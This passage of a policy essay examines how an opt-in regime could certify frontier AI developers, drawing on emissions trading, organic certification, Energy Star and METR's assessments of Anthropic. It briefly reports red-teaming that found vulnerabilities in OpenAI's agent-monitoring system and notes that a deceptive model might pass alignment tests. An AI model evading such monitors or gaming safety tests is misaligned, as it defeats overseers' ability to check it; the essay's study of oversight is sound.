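Emissions from the eligible units that stayed out rose from 2.1 million tons in 1985 to 2.9 million in 1995. Montero estimated that an average unit in one sample had a 32 percent chance of joining, but would have had an 84 percent chance if its free allocation gave it one standard deviation more excess allowances than average.

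The real cuts saved money, because volunteered units could often reduce pollution more cheaply than units that were required to take part. They didn't lower total emissions, because the utilities could use or sell the allowances that the cuts freed up. The excess allowances raised total emissions. Montero weighed these effects and estimated a net loss of about $2 million, with a plausible range from a $25 million loss to a $21 million gain. This assumes that a ton of sulfur dioxide does $300 of harm. With the EPA's estimate of $2,326, the loss could reach several hundred million dollars.

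No utility had to cheat to produce this result. After environmental groups complained, regulators had tightened the formula by basing allowances on the lowest of four possible emission rates, but they didn't foresee how far falling rail prices would spread low-sulfur coal from Wyoming.

Some utilities joined to avoid stricter limits on another pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Units that opted in by January 1995 could avoid those limits permanently, and needed only one year in the program to qualify. Montero expected units that had joined only for this benefit to withdraw in 1996. AI developers could do the same if legal protection for a model outlasted their duties.

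AI safety practice can change faster than the price of coal. If a legislature based an entry standard on the testing developers did in 2026, all of them might exceed it by 2028 for commercial reasons, and joining would then give them legal protection for no extra work. A certifier with five applicants could instead examine what each one already does and require something more. But a developer that expected this would have a reason to delay improvements until after it applied, so that they would count toward the extra requirement. A common standard that included some duties no developer yet performs would mostly avoid that problem.

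### Three developers and a liability shield

An invented example shows how the entry standard and the inducement work together. Suppose a legislature offers protection from lawsuits to any developer that passes a safety standard. Full protection is worth $20 million a year to a careful developer, $60 million to an average one and $160 million to a careless one, because less careful developers expect more lawsuits. If the certifier checks strictly, meeting the standard costs the three $8 million, $50 million and $150 million a year, respectively.

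A developer joins if the protection is worth more than the added cost. The table shows each developer's yearly gain, in millions of dollars, under three designs.

| Design | Careful | Average | Careless | Who joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full protection, strict checks | 20 − 8 = 12 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 160 − 150 = 10 | All three |
| Half protection, strict checks | 10 − 8 = 2 | 30 − 50 = −20 | 80 − 150 = −70 | Only the careful one |
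| Half protection, lax checks | 10 − 8 = 2 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 80 − 15 = 65 | All three |

With full protection and strict checks, the scheme works as intended. The careless developer spends $150 million a year to become safer, although its margin is thin.

Halving the protection leaves only the careful developer, which has the least to change. The careless developer would drop out once the protection fell below about 94 percent of the full amount, the average developer below about 83 percent, and the careful developer below 40 percent. Legislators who trim a liability shield to satisfy its critics, as California's did with SB 813, could therefore lose the developers they most wanted to reach.

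The last design keeps the protection halved but lets the average and careless developers pass lax checks for $15 million each. Everyone joins again, so membership looks as good as under the first design. But the scheme now gives away protection worth $120 million a year, two-thirds of it to the careless developer. That developer is no safer, and it has less reason to become safer because it faces half as much liability as before.

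A legislature that isn't sure its certifiers can recognize a careless developer should not offer even weak protection from lawsuits. In this example, a small shield with light checks is the worst of the three designs, though it may look like a cautious start. A label or a faster permit would be a safer incentive to try, because its value doesn't automatically rise with the danger a company poses. If the checks are reliable, however, a generous shield works better in this example, because a small one attracts only the developer that needs the scheme least.

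These conclusions assume, among other things, that protection is worth much more to careless developers than to careful ones. The difference would shrink if the protection excluded reckless developers, as Ball's proposal does. It would also shrink if the careless developer were a small company, since a company that would go bankrupt after a disaster gains less from protection against the largest claims. And a careful developer with a billion users might expect more lawsuits than a careless one with a million.

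The cost of reform matters just as much. If the careless developer could copy its rivals' methods and meet the strict standard for $70 million, it would gain $10 million from joining even with half protection. A scheme might therefore recruit more of the right companies by helping new members improve, for instance with shared testing tools, than by spending the same money on a larger reward.

The most questionable assumption is that meeting the standard does nothing to prevent lawsuits. Suppose any developer that met it would face only the $20 million a year in claims that the careful developer faces. With half protection, the average developer would pay $50 million to comply and $10 million in remaining claims, which equals the $60 million it would lose to lawsuits by staying out. The careless developer would also break even, at $160 million. All three developers would then join if protection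 were any higher than one-half, so a standard that prevents harm may need to offer less protection than the table implies.

Finally, the example assumes that any developer can get through lax checks for $15 million. Even imperfect checks can prevent this if they make faking compliance expensive enough. With half protection, the careless developer will fake compliance only if that costs less than $80 million a year, including the risk of getting caught and losing its protection. For the average developer, the limit is $30 million. The more a scheme offers, the harder it must be to fake compliance, and the developer with the worst practices has reason to spend the most on faking it.

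## Checking that members comply

Shoppers can't tell by looking at a tomato whether the farmer used synthetic pesticides, so the "organic" label is worth paying for only if someone has checked the farm. American certifiers have inspected farms under national standards since 2002, and they have run into many of the problems that inspectors of AI developers would face, including a very large fraud.

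### How certifiers check an organic farm

Congress restricted the use of the word "organic" in 1990, and the Agriculture Department's national standards took effect 12 years later. Under those standards, a farm seeking certification applies to a state agency or private body that the department has accredited as a certifier.

The farm and the certifier agree on a written plan for how the farm will operate. The U.S. Code requires the farm to declare every year that it has not sold products as organic in violation of the rules, and it requires the certifier to inspect the farm in person each year. The certifier must also test some products for pesticide residues. The public can see the certification documents and laboratory results, which is far more than outsiders can see of most AI safety testing.

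For years the law didn't specify how many farms a certifier had to test. A rule in the Federal Register (2012) set the minimum at 5 percent of a certifier's operations each year, starting in 2013. At that rate, if a certifier chose farms at random, a farm would have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a test. Certifiers can improve on this by choosing riskier farms, but routine tests check for pesticides and wouldn't normally reveal some other violations, such as the use of synthetic fertilizer.

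A certifier that finds a violation sends the farm a notice, and the farm can correct the problem or dispute the finding. If neither succeeds, the certifier proposes to suspend or revoke the farm's certificate. The certifier can skip the first notice if the violation was willful. Once the certifier proposes a penalty, the farm can ask for mediation or appeal to the department. A suspended farm can apply for reinstatement, but revocation normally shuts a farm out for five years.

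The department can also fine anyone who knowingly sells ordinary food as organic. The 1990 act set the maximum at $10,000, and adjustments for inflation have since raised it to more than $20,000.

This gradual approach suits a farm that has lost some receipts, and it would suit a developer that files a report late. But a chance to correct the problem would help little once a dangerous model has escaped, so an AI scheme would need a way to stop a release or an internal test immediately.

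### A fraud that passed inspection

Between 2010 and 2017, a Missouri farmer named Randy Constant sold at least $142 million of grain as organic, though most of it wasn't. Constant had certified fields and told buyers the grain came from them, but much of it came from elsewhere. In 2019 a federal court sentenced Constant to just over ten years in prison.

Comparing a farm's organic sales with what its certified land could produce was a better check than visiting the fields, where an inspector could have found nothing wrong. If a farm has 1,000 certified acres that can each produce 150 bushels of corn, and it sells 600,000 bushels as organic, at least 450,000 came from somewhere else.

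The department's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which certifiers have had to apply since March 2024, requires this kind of check at annual inspections. Inspectors compare the amounts a business bought or grew with the amounts it sold, and they trace products back through its records. Each year, certifiers must also make unannounced inspections of at least 5 percent of the operations they certify. Many brokers and importers that were once outside the system now need certification, and every organic import needs an electronic certificate.

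It is hard to know how much fraud the rule has prevented, because undetected fraud doesn't appear in the figures. The amount of testing needed hasn't changed much. A department survey counted 17,445 certified organic farms in 2021, so testing 5 percent of them would mean about 870 farms a year.

A checker could apply the same arithmetic to computing power. A developer's chips can perform a limited number of operations in a month. If the training runs, experiments and customer use the developer declares account for only 60 percent of the operations the chips performed, the checker can ask about the other 40 percent. This might expose a secret training run even if every document about the declared runs was accurate.

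### Who picks and pays the checker

An organic farm chooses its certifier and pays the certifier's fees. The statute has rules against conflicts of interest, but the fee creates one, because a certifier that rejects a farm loses a customer.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

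Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. The reforms made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced several reforms together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. The auditors' higher pay may have helped too. An AI auditor has a more valuable reputation than a small engineering firm in Gujarat, but it would have far fewer clients, so it would lose more by offending one.

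The Illinois AI law lets large developers hire their own auditors, so a developer that disliked one year's findings could hire a different auditor the next. An opt-in regime could copy the Gujarat design more closely by charging every member a fee and having a government agency assign the auditors, so that developers would have no way to reward a lenient auditor.

Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem entirely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did let METR use its models for free. More importantly, METR can't do this work without access, and it acknowledged that criticizing companies' redactions could affect its future access.

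### Announced visits or surprise visits

Surprise inspections are most useful when a firm could use advance notice to hide a problem. A farmer could move a truckload of ordinary grain in an afternoon, but other problems take too long to hide. In a trial published in 2017, Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. The unannounced inspections didn't find significantly more failures.

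AI developers fall somewhere between farms and hospitals. A company could pause a risky experiment for the week of a visit, but faking six months of convincing computer logs would be harder. Inspectors would probably catch more through continuous access to those logs than through surprise visits to an office.

Anthropic has moved in this direction by starting to give a METR team "employee-like access," which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings. It could also end the arrangement, which is voluntary. A binding scheme should not let a member end such access while the member still has duties to check.

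### Reading documents or testing directly

Reading a company's documents can reveal a weak argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that weren't detailed enough. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but a reviewer with only the published report would not have.

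Outside testing of a model can reveal more, but not always enough. In June 2026, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, so METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities and needed harder ones. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

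Outsiders need access to a company's internal systems to check how it supervises its own AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, later spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors its AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR hasn't verified this, whereas an organic certifier would normally want to see the correction.

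Some risks are hard to check even from inside a company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science isn't yet good enough to support talk of "auditing" AI companies. No one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A duty to monitor these risks can't be binding until people agree on how to measure them.

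A scheme should therefore begin with duties that someone can check, and fund research on measuring the rest. The table gives a rough ranking.

| Duty | What the checker needs | How well a checker could do it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and file reports on time | Public documents and filing dates | Very well |
| Run a named set of tests before release | Test records and the model, to repeat some tests | Well, though a model may have trained on similar tests |
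| Monitor AI agents in-house | Access to staff and systems, and permission to attack the monitoring | Fairly well, but a weakness can appear after the visit |
| Spend a minimum share of computing power on safety | Complete usage records and a definition of safety work | Possibly well, if the developer can't withhold records |
| Keep AI from speeding up research beyond a limit | Nearly all of the company's research data | Poorly |
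| Show that a model won't resist human control | A test that a deceptive model couldn't pass | No reliable method exists |

### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

The November assessment is probably the best example so far of how much an outside checker can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data also covered several stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to METR as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

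METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, to AI, but called this substantially uncertain.

The main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

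These ranges would make a numerical limit very hard to enforce. If members promised to slow down once AI had doubled their rate of progress, one expert could truthfully testify that Anthropic had passed the limit and another that it hadn't come close.

Anthropic had already run into this difficulty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks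 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public still can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about what might slow research down. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason to leave it out of a published safety assessment.

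METR did have some protection, because it could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table describing the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. A binding scheme should give every checker at least these rights.

In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report without redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined on December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the company.

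Byrne's request sensibly suggests that a secret can be too dangerous to publish and still be safe to show to a regulator. Khan proposes that developers file a confidential, unredacted version of their safety reports with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. Organic farming needs no such arrangement, because a farmer can do little harm with a rival's laboratory report.

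Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but a developer that can cancel a check can stop it from finding a violation. If a scheme required members to devote a share of their computing power to safety, the checker would need a legal right to see records of how they used it.

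### Who checks the checker

Organic certifiers answer to the Agriculture Department, which can withdraw their accreditation. In Gujarat, the second team of engineers checked auditors more directly, by measuring some of the same chimneys again, so an auditor who invented a reading ran a real risk of being caught.

AI evaluators have no comparable supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the industry, too small, and powerless if Anthropic withdraws its cooperation. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also disclosed that, during the November assessment, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer.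 METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. The charge that METR isn't independent is less convincing, because it has published two reviews in 2026 in which it disagreed with Anthropic on important points. But those reviews show only that METR's current staff have been willing to criticize a company that has so far allowed it. A law should not depend on every future evaluator being as candid and every developer being as tolerant.

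The simplest safeguard to borrow from Gujarat would be to have a second team repeat a random part of each assessment without seeing the first team's answer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter, as well as access. Repeating an assessment would be expensive, and few people have the skills to do it. A scheme could also ban evaluators from taking jobs with a developer for a year or two after assessing it. This would protect their independence but probably make them harder to recruit.

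### Private assessors or government testers

If all clients pay the same, a certifier with 2,000 farms loses 0.05 percent of its fees by rejecting one, while an AI assessor with two of the five frontier developers as clients would lose half its income by driving one away. This is why Thomas doubted that competing certifiers would be strict.

There may not be enough work for a market anyway. If each of the five developers had one assessment a year the size of METR's in November, the work would take about three full-time people in total. Placing six people permanently inside each company would take 30. One or two organizations could employ even several times that many. METR alone has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

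Large consulting firms could survive on other business, and Anthropic already uses Accenture as an evaluator. But a firm with a small auditing contract may hope to sell the developer much larger services. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An opt-in regime would have to write such criteria into its rules and ban assessors from selling the developer anything else. Auditors that qualify under SB 813 might be a useful starting list.

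The alternative is government testing, which Khan thinks could be faster and more independent. Governments hold classified intelligence and employ experts on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but they mostly lack access to the models, experience with the newest testing methods, and enough staff with the skills that developers hire for.

A testing requirement can become a formality if the tester lacks the capacity to work quickly. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would have CAISI, the federal AI testing center, evaluate frontier models before release. But as Khan points out, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would miss many deadlines. Making developers wait for the agency would protect the public better, but fewer developers would volunteer to join.

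With about five developers, a competitive market of private assessors looks like the worst option, because the developers would have most of the bargaining power. It would be better for a government agency to run the weapons-related tests itself and assign outside teams to the rest, paying them from members' fees. The agency should receive every report without redactions.

Government testing would have the same weakness as relying on the FTC, because an administration could cut the testing agency's staff or tell it to pass everyone. The outside teams should therefore have the right to publish their overall conclusions without permission from the agency or the developer, and to say when either has withheld evidence that would change a reader's mind.

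## Raising the standard after firms have joined

Even the best checker can enforce only the duties in the rules, and those duties go out of date. A safety test that is hard to pass when a developer joins may be easy two models later. Eco-labels have a similar problem, because televisions and refrigerators keep getting more efficient. Energy Star, an American label for energy-saving products, and the EU Ecolabel, which covers many kinds of goods and services, both date from 1992 and have had to raise their criteria many times.

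### How two eco-labels revise their criteria

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 66/2010* (2009), the EU Ecolabel's criteria for each type of product should match roughly the best 10 to 20 percent of products on the market when the European Commission adopts them. The Commission also gives each set of criteria an expiry date, which creates a deadline for revising them. A full revision requires three reports, a public consultation and at least two open meetings. One revision that the Commission relaunched in June 2023 didn't reach a vote until June 2025.

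A company that wins the label signs a contract with a national body, and the contract ends when the criteria expire. If the Commission extends the criteria unchanged, the contract normally renews automatically. If the Commission tightens them and a product falls short, the company must stop labeling new stock but has six months to clear existing stock. Some revisions allow longer, such as the new criteria for paint, which give existing holders 18 months to adapt, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *EU Ecolabel update*. A company can also leave at any time with three months' notice, so it never has to accept a standard it hasn't seen.

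Energy Star aims for roughly the top 25 percent of models available when a specification takes effect, according to the EPA's *Strategic Vision and Guiding Principles* (2012). The agency reviews fast-changing products every two years. It reviews others at least every three years, or when qualifying products reach about 35 percent of the market. Manufacturers report their shipments, so the agency can track that share. The EPA's *Revising or Establishing an ENERGY STAR Product Specification* (2017) allows at least four weeks for comments on most drafts. The U.S. Code (2014) sets a default of 270 days between adopting new criteria and applying them.

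Energy Star's criteria can loosen as well as tighten. In 2006 the EPA lowered the required efficiency of oil furnaces from 90 to 83 percent. Builders in the Northeast had said they couldn't find qualifying furnaces and were installing ones that met only the 78 percent minimum. Lowering the requirement made sense because the stricter one was pushing buyers toward the least efficient furnaces.

Agencies can also stop updating the criteria. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*, the EPA hasn't worked on updating specifications since early 2025, when news emerged that it planned to eliminate the program. The Energy Department is due to take it over by July 2027. This pause came even though the statute requires the agencies to update the criteria "regularly".

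An AI scheme could copy these timetables but not the percentages, because the top quarter of five developers is about one company. An eco-label also helps shoppers choose only if some products fail, whereas the goal of a safety scheme should be for every developer to pass.

### Televisions, from 318 watts to 108

Before November 2008, Energy Star didn't limit how much power a television could use while it was on. For some time, more than 90 percent of the market qualified, but the EPA waited to revise the standard until it had a fair way to test different screen technologies. It then set three limits in quick succession. The table shows the maximum power, in watts, for high-definition sets of four sizes.

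| Start date | 32-inch | 42-inch | 50-inch | 60-inch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2008 | 120 | 208 | 318 | 391 |
| May 2010 | 78 | 115 | 153 | 210 |
| September 2011 | 55 | 81 | 108 | 108 |

The 2008 limits come from the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Program Requirements for Televisions*, and the 2010 limits from a later edition of the same requirements. The limit for a 50-inch set fell by 66 percent in less than three years. The last step also ended the extra allowance for screens larger than about 50 inches, so the limit for a 60-inch set ended up 72 percent lower than in 2008.

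Manufacturers also had less time than they expected. The EPA had scheduled the 108-watt limit for May 2012, but its *ENERGY STAR Program Requirements Product Specification for Televisions* brought it forward by seven months.

The falling limits don't show how much electricity the label saved, because the EPA bases its limits largely on what the best models already achieve, and screens were becoming more efficient anyway.

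Each television has to meet the specification in force on the day its manufacturer finishes assembling it. A 50-inch set that used 150 watts could carry the label if it was made in August 2011, but not if it was made that October. Sets already in people's homes were unaffected. An AI model doesn't have a comparable date, because its developer may keep running it for customers long after releasing it. A scheme would have to specify whether new duties cover models already in use. They probably should, at least when they address a danger that lasts as long as the model is available.

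### Fifteen fake products

Tighter limits do little good if manufacturers can invent their test results. Under the 318-watt limit, manufacturers were trusted to test their own televisions and certify that the sets passed.

*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test of this system by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. Investigators set up four fake manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and hadn't decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

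The approved products included a gas-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that because the efficiency figures were plausible, probably nobody had read the description. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Real companies asked to buy products from two of the fake manufacturers because the program listed them as partners.

Energy Star required outside verification for only four of the 20 products. Officials followed up on that requirement for a ventilation fan and a light bulb, and rejected both. But for a room air cleaner, they asked whether the product met a safety standard and accepted an email saying that it did. Officials running an AI scheme could make the same mistake by accepting a developer's summary of an outside evaluation without contacting the evaluator.

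GAO didn't examine the checks on products already in stores, but there were few of them. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) notes that the EPA tested 244 models between 2002 and 2009, while the program had more than 40,000 by 2009.

The EPA and the Energy Department had already agreed in September 2009 to require outside testing, so the undercover test wasn't the original reason for reform. From January 2011, an EPA-recognized certifier had to approve each new product using results from a recognized laboratory. Certifiers also had to retest some products each year (at least 10 percent of certified models, according to a page on ENERGY STAR testing). They took samples from stores or warehouses where possible, and manufacturers couldn't choose the samples.

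### Whether tighter rules drove members out

Manufacturers had to accept the EPA's new testing rules by November 30, 2010, to remain partners. The agency didn't track how many declined, so we can't tell from this case how many members a scheme loses when it becomes stricter.

The available evidence suggests that most stayed. GAO interviewed 23 randomly selected manufacturers, too few to represent all manufacturers. Almost all said participating had become more expensive, but almost all planned to stay, though some might label fewer products. About half thought a new "Most Efficient" award could harm the program by making the ordinary label look second-rate. More than half of that group said they would consider leaving or certifying fewer products because of the award, the cost of certification or other reasons.

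Tighter criteria are meant to remove products, but they needn't drive out companies. The EPA estimated that more than 87 percent of standard dishwasher models would meet one specification, but only 21 percent would meet its replacement. A manufacturer could lose the label on most of its dishwashers and remain a partner because the rest still qualified. A frontier developer might have only one leading model, and if that model couldn't meet a new standard, the developer might lose its membership.

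Manufacturers also had strong reasons to stay. Federal agencies generally had to buy products with the label or an equivalent designation, and many rebates required it. Some manufacturers told GAO that they needed the label to get their products into important stores. They complained that they had no independent way to appeal the decisions of a program with this much power over their sales. GAO recommended that the EPA consider creating an independent appeals process. An AI scheme would need such a process even more if it could raise members' duties while preventing them from leaving.

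The prospect of losing members can also weaken a revision before it takes effect. When the EPA proposed a stricter limit on heat loss through windows, manufacturers objected that it would require large investments and make qualifying windows too expensive. The final version was milder than some people had hoped, according to NEEA's *ENERGY STAR Windows Doors and Skylights Version 7.0 Evaluation* (2025), and qualifying windows didn't lose much market share. Low losses after a revision may therefore mean only that the revision required little change.

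### Four ways to raise members' duties

A scheme can revise its duties on a schedule, adopt an outside standard automatically, let members vote, or tie the duties to what AI models can do.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk for frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled revision | Members can plan for it | Models may change faster than the schedule |
| Automatic adoption of an outside standard | Updates don't need a new political decision | The outside body may weaken its standard or write it for another purpose |
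| Member vote | Members know which duties are practical | A few rivals can protect themselves or burden a competitor |
| Capability trigger | Duties rise when the danger does | Members may dispute or manipulate the measurement |

The choice of method also determines what happens when the regulator does nothing. An Energy Star specification stays as it is until the EPA changes it, whereas the Ecolabel criteria expire and the contracts end unless the European Commission acts.

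Federal rules for testing toilets have a more useful default. Under the U.S. Code, the Energy Secretary must adopt later revisions of a named industry standard unless the Secretary formally finds that they don't meet the law's requirements. An AI scheme could treat a respected testing body's updates the same way, so an agency would have to explain publicly why it was rejecting one.

Letting members vote on the rules is risky when there are so few. If any three of five developers could change the rules, three that were struggling with a duty could repeal it. A scheme could instead let three members tighten a duty but require all five to loosen it. But three developers could then adopt a test that they already pass and a rival fails. Energy Star avoids a version of this problem by refusing to set a specification that only one manufacturer can meet. An outside agency could review the members'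 votes for similar favoritism.

Capability triggers suit frontier AI best in principle. For example, a developer might have to protect its model much more strongly against theft once the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon. That duty could apply within weeks if progress was fast, or never if no model became that capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already ties safeguards to capabilities, though the company wrote the policy itself and can change it.

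Measurement is the weak point, because a range as wide as METR's for Anthropic's speed-up leaves room to argue about whether a threshold has been reached. The duty could begin when the top of the checker's range reaches the threshold, so that doubt leads to more caution. Some duties would then begin too early, and developers would probably demand a larger inducement. A scheduled review would still be necessary, because the tests behind the triggers go out of date.

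### A five-year example

A developer deciding whether to join has to consider the duties it may face later. Suppose membership is worth $30 million a year and costs $20 million, but with probability *q*, stricter duties will raise the annual cost to $45 million from year three.

The developer gains 10 in each of the first two years, or 20 in total. If the duties stay the same, it gains another 30 over the last three years. If they rise, it loses 15 for each year it remains, or 45 if it stays for all three.

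A developer that may leave freely will quit when the duties rise, so for it the expected value of joining is:

*20 + 30(1 − q) = 50 − 30q*

A developer that must stay for all five years has to include the possible loss:

*20 + 30(1 − q) − 45q = 50 − 75q*

| Chance that duties rise | Value of joining if free to leave | Value of joining if locked in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 38 | 20 |
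| 60% | 32 | 5 |
| 80% | 26 | −10 |
| 100% | 20 | −25 |

With free exit, the developer always joins but never carries out the stricter duties. A lock-in would make it carry them out, but it would then join only if *q* is below two-thirds. If *q* is 80 percent, the developer stays out under a lock-in, whereas with free exit it joins and carries out the milder duties for at least two years.

The case for binding frontier AI developers once they join is strongest when stricter duties will probably become necessary, but that is also when developers have the most reason not to join.

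A scheme can soften the trade-off in several ways:

- *Cap the increase.* If the cost can't rise above 35, joining a locked scheme is worth 50 − 45*q*. The developer joins even if it is certain that the duties will rise.
- *Give more notice.* If the cost of 45 can't begin until year four, joining is worth 50 − 50*q*, so the developer joins unless the increase is certain.
- *Offer a larger reward.* Raising the reward from 30 to slightly more than 35 a year makes a locked scheme worth joining at any value of *q*.

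A larger reward can also keep members that are free to leave, but it costs more than locking them in. Once the duties rise, the reward must be at least 45 a year to keep them, which adds 45 over the last three years. With a lock-in, adding about 25 over all five years is enough. The difference of 20 is the profit from the first two years, which a developer that is free to leave can keep without facing the stricter duties.

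A cap costs the government nothing, but it could rule out the most important duty. If protecting a dangerous model costs 45, a scheme with a cap of 35 can't require it. An exception for emergencies would help, but developers would have to guess how often the government would use it. Published capability triggers would make that easier to predict.

The example treats *q* as fixed, but real developers would try to lower it. Members free to leave could threaten to go, and locked-in members would lobby hard against any increase, much as the window manufacturers did. The example also assumes that the stricter duties apply only to members. If a legislature imposed them on everyone in year three, leaving wouldn't save the developer anything.

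### From company safety frameworks to law

Voluntary standards sometimes become law for everyone. In 2005, Congress required all traffic signals to meet Energy Star's level. The EPA then suspended the label for traffic signals, because a stricter version would have saved little more energy. In 2007, Congress set minimum standards for dehumidifiers that were at least as strict as Energy Star's for many sizes, so the EPA made the label stricter. Australia's grocery code, which at first bound only the supermarket chains that signed it, also became mandatory.

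The safety frameworks of AI companies followed a similar path. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to write frameworks. Around the Paris summit of February 2025, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 released frameworks and Google DeepMind updated its own, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. That September, California enacted SB 53, which made frameworks compulsory for large developers, and New York and Illinois followed.

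Wildeford considers this a normal way to make safety rules. Airlines also adopted voluntary standards that later became the basis for federal regulation. A voluntary trial is especially useful when the risks are new and a badly designed rule could do harm. But Wildeford warns that aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI may not allow time to learn from failures. Companies can also abandon their promises before any law is passed. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

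The frameworks probably made SB 53 easier to pass, because leading companies had already written them and could comply without changing much. But legislators may not have needed the companies to go first. The European Union reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, when very few developers had published a framework.

There is less evidence that volunteering delayed legislation. California's legislators cited uneven voluntary reporting as a reason to act. They had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, three months after the Seoul promises. It would have required outside audits and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, which delayed legislation by a year. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, not that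 companies were already doing enough.

Volunteering may have had more effect on what the law requires. SB 53 lets each company choose the contents of its framework, much as companies did before, and it lacks SB 1047's audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases. The companies' frameworks gave legislators a milder model to copy, although Newsom's veto of SB 1047 could explain the difference by itself, since legislators needed a bill he would sign. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe what California would have passed without those frameworks.

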